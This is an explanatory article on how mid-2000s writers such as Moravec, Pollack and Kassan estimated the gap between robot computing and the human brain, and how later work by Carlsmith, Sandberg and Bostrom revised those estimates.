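# How far short of general robot intelligence AI was thought to be in the mid-2000s, and how the estimates have aged

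## What does it mean to say that robot intelligence was orders of magnitude short?

General robot intelligence is the ability of a robot to do the range of physical tasks a person can, even with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places. No robot of the mid-2000s had it. Welding arms in car factories repeated fixed movements, and the robots in homes were mostly toys and vacuum cleaners. Between about 2003 and 2008, several computer scientists and writers tried to estimate the size of the gap. Their answers ranged from no gap at all to a factor of several hundred billion. People usually express such large factors in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. A machine that falls five orders of magnitude short would have to become 100,000 times better, by whatever measure the writer has chosen.

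Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, measured the shortfall in computing power. Moravec (2003) estimated that personal computers were 100,000 times too weak to do the work of a human brain, and that two or three more decades of progress might close the gap. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in the magazine *Skeptic* in 2006, the computer scientist Peter Kassan estimated that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times as complex as any artificial neural network (a program made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells). He thought the quest for artificial intelligence was futile.

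The claim has no single canonical source. The phrase appears in *AI Will Arise* (2007), a short essay by Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, written for the website Edge, which had asked scientists what they were optimistic about. The essay called sentient life forms "several orders of magnitude more complex than the most complicated systems" people had built, meaning software. Pollack measured complexity in lines of code. Engineering projects bog down somewhere between ten million and 100 million lines, and Pollack assumed that an animal mind would take tens of billions. Pollack's *Software Is a Cultural Solvent* (2001) had put the two figures at ten million and ten billion, a difference of three orders of magnitude. Nobody had measured the larger number. *AI Will Arise* supported it with an analogy to the living cells in a body, but gave their number as tens of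 billions, when a human body has tens of trillions.

Others made narrower or vaguer versions of the claim. Marshall Brain estimated the computing power needed for eyesight alone in *Robotic vision processing* (2004), a post on Brain's blog Robotic Nation. Brain imagined a program that did ten operations on each of 35 billion pixels, 60 times a second. That comes to 21 trillion operations a second, or about 10,000 of the Pentium 4 chips then on sale, and Brain expected ten chips to be enough within 20 years. Christoph Bartneck of Eindhoven University of Technology wrote, without giving a figure, in *Reflection on Robotic Intelligence* (2006) that robot builders were advancing quickly on appearance but were "far behind" with behaviour, and blamed the field of artificial intelligence for the lag.

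### A unit, a current level and a required level

Anyone who estimates the shortfall has to choose a unit, then judge how much of it current machines have and how much a robot would need. The shortfall is the required amount divided by the current amount. All three can be disputed, and the choice of unit affects the result most.

In 2004, Moravec's company Seegrid was building a self-navigating cart. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, put the cart's on-board computing at about a billion operations per second and the human brain's at 100 trillion, so the cart was 100,000 times short. Even if its program had been as long as any that a company could manage, and had contained the most complicated neural network in existence, the cart would have been at least 100 times short by Pollack's count of code and 600 billion times short by Kassan's measure. The cart was ahead of the brain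 in the speed of its electronics. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, put electronics "six to eight orders of magnitude faster" than the brain in *What about the Singularity?*, an undated essay, but added that the brain is many orders of magnitude more parallel, meaning that far more of its parts work at once.

| Unit | The cart | A person | Result for the cart |
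|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (Moravec) | 1 billion | 100 trillion | 5 orders of magnitude behind |
| Lines of code (Pollack) | at most 100 million | at least 10 billion | at least 2 orders behind |
| Complexity of the network (Kassan) | best artificial network | human cortex | nearly 12 orders behind |
| Speed of the parts (Kuipers) | electronic circuits | nerve cells | 6 to 8 orders ahead |

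These results are compatible, but they show that saying robots were "orders of magnitude short" means nothing without a unit of measurement.

Even with an agreed unit, estimates of the computing power required differed widely. J. Storrs Hall compared three in the book *Beyond AI* (2007), in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *HEPP*. Hall rated machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second, so a top-end personal computer of the time, at about 100 billion, scored 11. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought that a machine would have to simulate the brain nerve cell by nerve cell, which Hall scored at 16. Moravec's estimates averaged 13.5. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing computers were already adequate, so Hall put Minsky's target at 11. By these targets, the same computer was too slow by a factor of 100,000, too slow by a factor of about 300, or already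 fast enough.

The size of the shortfall depended on which computer was compared with the brain. Roboticists usually gave computer speeds in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, put high-end desktop machines at 1,000 MIPS, and the magazine that published the article reissued it in 2004. Moravec's 2008 update, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, put the best desktops at 50,000 MIPS and a home computer at about 10,000. Seegrid's carts ran on 5,000, and most industrial robots on less than 1,000. Moravec estimated the brain at 100 million MIPS, so the shortfall in 2008 was 2,000-fold for the best desktop, 10,000-fold for the home computer, 20,000-fold for the cart and more than 100,000-fold for the typical industrial robot. Moravec's headline number was the one for the home computer, which few robots carried.

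### Running a robot and training it

In these estimates, an operation is one elementary computer step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result. A thousand MIPS is a billion such steps a second. Later writers more often count FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and write FLOP/s for the number per second. The two counts are close enough for comparisons in powers of ten, though a chip may be much better at one kind of work than the other.

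Operations per second measure running compute, the processing power a robot needs to turn what its cameras see into a movement before the scene changes. Training compute is the total number of operations it takes to teach a model before anyone uses it. Because one is a rate and the other is a total, they can't be compared directly, just as a speed can't be compared with a distance.

Moravec saw early that a robot's programs could be trained on one computer and run on another. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he proposed that big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, should work through large sets of training examples under human supervision. The makers would then copy the finished programs and settings into any number of robots with modest processors. If the robot does a billion operations a second, the factory machine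 does a trillion, or about 2.6 quintillion in 30 days. The robot's own processor would need 82 years to do the same work. The mid-2000s estimates of the shortfall leave out this training almost entirely. They compare the computer in the robot, or on the desk, with an adult brain.

### Moravec's paradox

The estimates reflected a puzzling gap between what computers and robots could do. Computers had been better than people at arithmetic since the 1950s, and by the late 1990s one had beaten the world chess champion, yet robots could barely cross a cluttered room. Moravec said in 1988 that it was fairly easy to bring a computer up to adult level at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and Minsky made similar observations in the same decade. The idea that machines struggle with things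 people find easy, such as seeing and moving, and often do well at things people find hard became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been finding food and escaping predators for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined their nervous systems until the work feels effortless. Arithmetic is recent, and people do it badly because they use organs that evolved for something else. On Hall's logarithmic scale, a person calculating with pencil and paper scores about minus two, or a hundredth of an operation per second, while the same person's brain scores 16, a difference of 18 orders of magnitude between what the brain can do and what it achieves at arithmetic.

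If that is right, early researchers were misled by comparing computers with clerks. Because a computer could outdo thousands of clerks, they concluded that it must have more than enough power to stack children's blocks. It would already have lacked the power for such skills, which nobody thought of as intelligence.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reads the paradox as a statement about what AI researchers find worth working on, one that doesn't predict which problems will turn out to be hard. Researchers don't work on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the examples that come to mind are easy for one and hard for the other. This is a fair warning against treating the paradox as a law, but it still describes robots around 2005 well.

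### What robots could do at the time

The commercial successes were simple machines. The Roomba, a small vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, had sold 1.2 million units, according to a press report that Marshall Brain quoted in Robotic Nation's *Where are the robots?* (2005). It moved at random, sensed only the obstacles immediately around it and could get trapped in clutter, as Moravec noted in Scientific American. Robosapien, a $100 toy that walked, danced and burped, had sold about 1.5 million by January 2005. Sony's robot dog AIBO was far more capable, and university teams programmed AIBOs to play soccer against each other, with some passing and blocking. But AIBO cost more than $1,000, and Sony stopped selling it in February 2006. Bartneck thought other entertainment robots also risked being discontinued, because owners lost interest once the novelty wore off and stopped recharging the batteries.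 Laboratory demonstrations could make robots seem more intelligent than they were, because researchers often had a hidden person control the robot, or let it act more or less at random and left the audience to read intelligence into it.

Real progress had come in navigation. In March 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert. Fifteen started, and none got further than 5% of the 142-mile course. At the second race, on October 8, 2005, 23 started and five finished. Stanley, a converted Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, acknowledge how much the rules had simplified the task. Two hours before the start the organisers gave each team the route as a list of 2,935 points, with the width of the corridor and the speed limits, so no vehicle had to plan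 its way. Officials also paused slower vehicles so that none had to overtake a moving rival. The vehicles still had to find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

The race is also evidence of what was holding robots back. Stanley carried six computers with Pentium M processors, an ordinary laptop chip. Three drove the car, one recorded data and two sat idle. The two races were 19 months apart. If computing power doubled every year, as Moravec reported for the 1990s, computers would have become about three times as powerful in that time. Most of the improvement must have come from better software, sensors and testing. DARPA had told competitors beforehand that a stock pickup truck could physically complete the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem.

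Experimental robots could map and navigate an office building they had never seen. The best could do this for days before getting lost, but commercial buyers wanted six months without a failure. By late 2007 Seegrid had sold its first dozen carts, which pulled loads along a route after a person had walked them through it once.

Brooks, who headed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Laura Spinney for *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* (2005) that the field had become "pretty good at navigation" over 20 years. "But none of the robots manipulates the environment," he added, and none really understood the objects it came across outside the laboratory. His targets were the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie a shoelace, and the object recognition of a toddler, who can recognize a cup whatever its shape or size. Factory arms did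 handle objects, but only where engineers had arranged the parts and scripted the movements.

Moravec held that robot arms were already good enough for manual work and that the artificial brain was lacking. But a reader of Robotic Nation who worked in automotive engineering commented that a general-purpose robot would have many moving parts at the limits of materials and manufacturing, and that making it durable would take years even after the software and processors were ready. None of the published factors included this mechanical work.

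### Hardware or complexity

Moravec argued that robots behaved like insects because their computers had about the power of an insect's nervous system. As computers became more powerful, robots would match the abilities of lizards, then mice, then monkeys, and finally people, which he expected by 2040. He expected useful robots well before then, since tasks like sweeping a floor don't require the computing power of a whole human brain.

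Kassan thought AI researchers did not know what to build. Given unlimited computing power, Kassan wrote, "we wouldn't know what to do with it". Neuroscience had no unifying theory, nobody had built a working computer model of even a worm's nervous system, and faster chips would not provide either.

An older view shared Kassan's diagnosis but not the pessimism. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had argued in the 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. On that view, there was no hardware shortfall, and no one could say how long the breakthroughs would take.

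In his Scientific American article, Moravec conceded that if the hardware view was wrong, people would one day find particular human or animal skills that robots still could not master after their computers had matched the computing power of the whole brain.

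## How did Hans Moravec calculate a 100,000-fold shortfall?

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, so Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because a computer could already do its work. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power it would take to replace a retina, then scaled that figure up to the size of a brain.

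The retina detects edges and motion as well as light. Its light-sensitive cells feed three kinds of intermediate cell, which feed about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points, which usually marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which usually marks motion. Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion. Moravec had worked on such programs since the early 1970s, so he knew roughly how many computer instructions each detection took.

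The calculation has five steps:

1. The retina makes about a million detections for each image, one per ganglion cell.
2. It processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
3. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If all of it computes as densely as the retina does, it is worth 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second.
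5. The computer in a robot of 2004 did about a billion (10^9) operations per second. Dividing 10^14 by 10^9 gives 100,000.

The billions in the third and fifth steps cancel out, because Moravec reckoned that a robot of 2004 had as much computing power as one retina. The 100,000-fold shortfall is therefore the ratio of a brain's volume to a retina's.

Moravec also calculated the shortfall by weight. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) put nervous tissue at 50,000 MIPS per gram, which gives 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram brain and a 75,000-fold shortfall. Moravec described the 75 million as almost 100 million. The per-gram figure comes from the same retina estimate as the first calculation, 1,000 MIPS for 0.02 grams of tissue, so the agreement between the two results confirms the arithmetic but adds no evidence. Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

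Moravec also assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without copying the cells. Simulating each neuron would take a much more powerful computer. His figure of 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second.

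### Support from chess and memory

Moravec offered two checks that did not depend on the retina. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips, and an ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) therefore rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check would also have fit a figure for the brain ten times lower or higher.

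The other check used memory. Computers had kept to about one megabyte of memory per MIPS throughout their history, because users find a machine sluggish if it takes much longer than a second to run through its memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which again corresponds to 100 million MIPS at the same ratio. This match depends on a guess about what a synapse stores, and it assumes that a ratio that suited computer buyers also applies to brains.

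### How the estimate rose

The figure of 10^14 was Moravec's third estimate. In his note of April 2004, he recalled that his first, in the 1970s, compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, or 40 trillion changes a second. The PDP-10, a mainframe common in AI laboratories, made fewer than ten million. Moravec concluded that the brain was about a million times as powerful, though his figures give more than four million. Since the PDP-10 ran about a million instructions a second, that put the brain at roughly a trillion (10^12) instructions a second. Other researchers thought this horribly pessimistic.

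In the mid-1980s Moravec switched to basing his estimate on the retina. He estimated that the retina performs a billion operations per second, scaled that up by the number of neurons, and got ten trillion (10^13) for the brain. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he compared the retina to a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers, and the brain to ten thousand of them. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, on the grounds that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14 operations per second.

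| Period | Method | Brain, operations per second | Shortfall of a 1 MIPS computer | Shortfall of a 2004 robot computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching operations | 10^12 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 100 million | 100,000 |

If Moravec had kept to his first method, he would have estimated that the robot of 2004 was a thousand times too weak. His figure for the retina did not change after the mid-1980s, so the last tenfold rise in his overall estimate came entirely from his choice of multiplier.

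Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, described the personal computers of 1999 as a million times too weak. His estimate of the brain had not changed by 2003, so the fall to 100,000 came from faster computers.

### Volume or neuron count?

Moravec's measurements of the retina do not quite give a factor of 100,000. In 1998 he described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. That is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In 2003 he described it as two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the brain about 48,000 times as large.

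Other measurements lower the ratio much further. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), an investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites dimensions from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that imply a retina of 0.4 grams, compared with the 0.02 grams Moravec used. The heavier retina lowers both the multiplier and the shortfall to about 4,000.

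Counting neurons also gives a smaller multiplier. The retina has about 100 million and the brain about 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg preferred this multiplier in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges between Moravec and his readers. Sandberg allowed for up to a trillion neurons in the brain, which would raise the ratio to as much as 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller multiplier means that it was too large.

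Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same materials and energy. He therefore expected it to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however many cells that took. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a reasonable argument against counting neurons, but it supports counting synapses more than measuring volume. Carlsmith found an estimate of about a billion synapses in the retina, but not its source, and estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in the brain. Moravec's multiplier is at the low end of the range these figures imply.

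| What the multiplier compares | Brain divided by retina, which is also the shortfall in 2004 | Brain, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | about 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10^14 to 10^15 |

All four rows use an estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina. If that estimate is right, the robot of 2004 fell short by a factor of at least 1,000 on every measure, and possibly by a factor of a million.

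### Is the retina worth 1,000 MIPS?

The number of instructions per detection was approximate. By 2003 Moravec was allowing "a few hundred" for each one, and at 300, matching the retina would take 3,000 MIPS. People stop seeing separate frames at roughly ten images a second, the rate he used, though they can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Different choices of instruction count and image rate could change the answer by a factor of a few.

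A reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches and ignored the machinery inside them. Moravec replied that he had compared the whole retina with a program that did the same job, and so had allowed for every mechanism in it, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

The retina does more than a program that only finds edges and motion. Carlsmith reports that it can also anticipate the position of a moving object, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and suppress its output while the eye jumps from one point to another. Moravec left out these functions, some of which neuroscientists may already have known about.

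Later research shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the retina's job is defined. Two groups of neuroscientists trained artificial neural networks to predict the pulses that individual ganglion cells send when an animal's retina views natural scenes. Carlsmith calculated that their models would need about 10 million and 100 million FLOP/s per ganglion cell, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second. At those rates, a whole retina would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, about what Moravec thought sufficient for the entire brain.

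This is weak evidence that Moravec was wrong by so much. A robot can see without reproducing every pulse in an animal's optic nerve. The computation needed per cell also depends on how many cells share a network. One of the models needed about 20 billion operations to predict a single cell's output for one second, but its makers estimated it would need only 22 billion for 2,500 cells. Carlsmith gave these figures less weight than other kinds of evidence. But they undermine Moravec's argument that comparing whole functions avoids the uncertainties of neuroscience, because someone still has to decide which functions matter.

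The estimate also depends on whether the retina is typical of the brain. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed it with more computation than ordinary nervous tissue. But he thought the figure could also be too low, because the retina has to be transparent, which may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

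Retinal circuits also have fewer connections and less feedback than cortical circuits, and they probably change less with experience. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and assumed that memory, planning and the control of a hand need the same amount per cubic centimetre of brain.

### The animal scale

The same conversion gives a rating for any animal. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, a guppy's 0.01-gram brain rates 500 MIPS, which Moravec rounded to 1,000. For very small nervous systems, he could use 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. A housefly with 100,000 neurons then rates 100 MIPS. In 1976 he had attributed a thousand neurons to a slug and a million to a bee, which gives them ratings of 1 and 1,000 MIPS respectively.

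The ratings of larger animals shifted from one article to the next:

| Animal | Moravec, 2000 | Moravec, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | 10,000 MIPS |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 300,000 MIPS |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 10 million MIPS |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | 300 million MIPS |

Moravec did not explain the increases. The 2003 article contains both human figures. It derives almost 100 million MIPS from the retina and later gives 300 million for a humanlike robot, which would have made the shortfall 300,000-fold. The mouse figure is also inconsistent with his 2000 estimate of 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain, since a mouse's brain weighs less than a gram. The scale is useful for little more than comparing powers of ten.

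An animal's rating is the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour if someone wrote the right program. Moravec thought that robots had behaved roughly like animals with the same rating as their computers. In 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course under the control of a 1 MIPS mainframe, and he judged this "sluglike". Commercial robots with 10 MIPS could follow a few chosen landmarks, but they became lost if someone moved a marker or blocked a corridor, much as a streetlight traps a moth that steers by the moon. These comparisons are apt, but they are one roboticist's impressions, because Moravec did not score robots and animals on the same tasks.

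Moravec believed that a guppy's 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide a robot reliably through unfamiliar buildings, so by his estimate there was no shortfall for that job in 2003.

### Robots in the 1990s

The calculation so far shows that robots had much less computing power than brains, but not that this was what held them back. Moravec drew on the history of his own field to argue that it was.

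Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew about 100,000-fold, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because AI researchers' budgets had fallen as fast as computers improved. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces this decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Moravec had complained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that AI researchers avoided the subject, partly because they feared that admitting the problem would make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

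Around 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and their power began to rise. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993, more than 100 by 1997 and 1,000 by about 2000. Moravec listed what robot vision could do at each level:

| Computing power | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
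| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row was a projection. Programs could already pick parts out of a bin, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. The same task would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

Moravec's own programs for the Stanford Cart in 1980 and for mapping in 2000 each processed about 20 sets of stereoscopic images. The older program ran on a 1 MIPS computer and located a few dozen points, and the Cart blundered every few tens of metres. The newer one ran on a 1,000 MIPS computer and took about 100,000 distance measurements, enough for a map that looked like a blurred photograph. Reading and speech recognition had improved similarly. Programs that read printed text reasonably well appeared when computers reached about 10 MIPS, using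 rules that people had written for the shapes of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

### Did computing power cause the improvement?

McCarthy had already raised a serious objection in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough memory and time. McCarthy calculated from Moravec's estimates that a PDP-10 should be able to process a million-point image fully in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only thing missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion, and nobody had. McCarthy saw no guarantee that even a billion times more processing power would be enough with the ideas then available, though he acknowledged that the shortest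 path to AI might well include a millionfold increase.

The 1976 essay contains a partial answer. Moravec wrote that faster computers would let researchers test competing methods by experiment and keep the ones that worked. At nearly two days per image, a laboratory could process only about 200 images a year, hardly enough to find the mistakes in a program. So even when a field lacks the right program, slow computers can hold it back by delaying the search for one. Faster computers would speed up that search, but they wouldn't guarantee that the program will be ready when the computer is.

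Hanson thought Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by a program's knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect results on those to improve with faster hardware. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply the knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under existing circumstances.

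Hanson also asked why, in that case, funders should not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, computers double in power every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so the hardware is ready in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers, it is ready in year 14, but Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. His model therefore also depends on the number of experiments, and Hanson pointed out that Moravec had not said how many were needed.

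Raw speed was also a poor guide to useful speed. Some AI laboratories had received a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

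That same year he found ways to cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping by a factor of about 100. Between 1992 and 2000, the speed of the computers he used for the work rose 50-fold, from 20 MIPS to 1,000. Even in Moravec's best example, better programming contributed at least as much as faster hardware.

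## Why do estimates of the brain's computing power differ so widely?

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations per second, is near the low end of the published estimates. The highest is 10^43, which would make the robot computer of 2004, at 10^9 operations per second, too slow by a factor of 10^34. The 10^43 figure is the computing power needed to track every molecule in a brain, and few people think a robot would need to do that.

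Most of the estimates come from four methods, and each needs only a short calculation:

| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| Scaling up a known function | Computing power that does one part's job ÷ that part's share of the brain |
| Counting synapses | Synapses × signals per second at each × operations per signal |
| Simulating cells | Simulated parts × operations per update × updates per second |
| Energy limit | Power the brain uses ÷ least energy an operation can take |

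### Scaling up a known function

Moravec scaled up from the retina. Ray Kurzweil scaled up from two other parts of the brain in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose figures Carlsmith reports. Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil took this to be the work of 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of a 10,000-neuron region of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, used 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for 100 billion neurons.

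By 2019 there were better programs to compare with the brain. The engineer Eric Drexler used a speech recognition system that ran on 10^9 FLOP/s and a translation system that ran on 10^11. He treated them as equivalent to 0.1% and 1% of the brain, which gives 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Carlsmith tried the method on a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person. The program uses a billion operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is roughly the human rate. Because people recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unusual pictures, Carlsmith multiplied this figure by 10, 100 or 1,000. He guessed that the task takes up between 0.003% and 1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

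The percentage is the weak point. Carlsmith compared the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The part of the brain that handles vision also predicts motion, responds to the animal's own movements and learns, and nobody knows how much of its capacity goes into naming objects.

### Counting synapses

Most estimates start from the brain's wiring. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the next cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. If enough of these changes add up, the next cell fires too.

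Carlsmith's count goes as follows:

1. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. A spike reaches each synapse between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive every second.
3. Each arrival costs between 1 and 100 operations, so the brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Adding the connection's strength to the receiving cell's voltage takes only one operation. The allowance of 100 also covers how a spike's effect builds up and fades over some thousandths of a second, and the changes in connection strength by which the brain learns. Carlsmith considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation, since neuroscientists do not know what learning rule the brain uses.

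Estimates also have to count the computation that determines when a neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron in simple models and about a million in a standard set of equations for the neuron's electrical currents. For 100 billion neurons, the total is again between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, so the overall range doesn't change.

Kurzweil's synapse count was at the upper end. He assumed 10^14 synapses, each ready for another signal after five thousandths of a second. If every synapse signaled constantly at that rate, the brain would handle 2 × 10^16 signals a second, which Kurzweil rounded to 10^16. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse and estimated about 10^17 operations per second.

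These rates are almost certainly too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study in which the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body does. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. At one operation per signal, that is between a tenth of Moravec's figure and the full figure.

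AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, used a similar count differently. It estimated that 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 spikes pass through synapses each second and compared this rate with supercomputers' results on a standard test of how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. Supercomputers followed about one link per second for every 500 to 600 FLOP/s of computing power. If the brain has the same balance between communication and calculation, which AI Impacts had not investigated, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

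### Simulating the cells

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out to estimate what it would take to copy a brain. By emulation they meant software that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. They described 11 levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics, and worked out the processing demands for eight of them. Five show the pattern:

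| Level | Simulated parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| 4. Neurons that fire | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrical state of small pieces of each cell | 10^15 pieces | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6. Chemicals in each piece | 10^18 quantities | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
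| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The published total for level 4 doesn't match its own inputs, which multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith noticed the discrepancy too.

The right level depends on how far down the details matter. An emulator for an old computer can copy only the bits and ignore the currents in the chips, because the currents do not affect the result as long as each bit is correct. If the brain has a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse, software can ignore everything below it. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation is infeasible if there is no such cut-off. In an informal poll at a workshop they held in Oxford in May 2007, most participants favoured a level between 4 and 6, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. People who attend a workshop on brain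 emulation are unlikely to be representative of neuroscientists in general.

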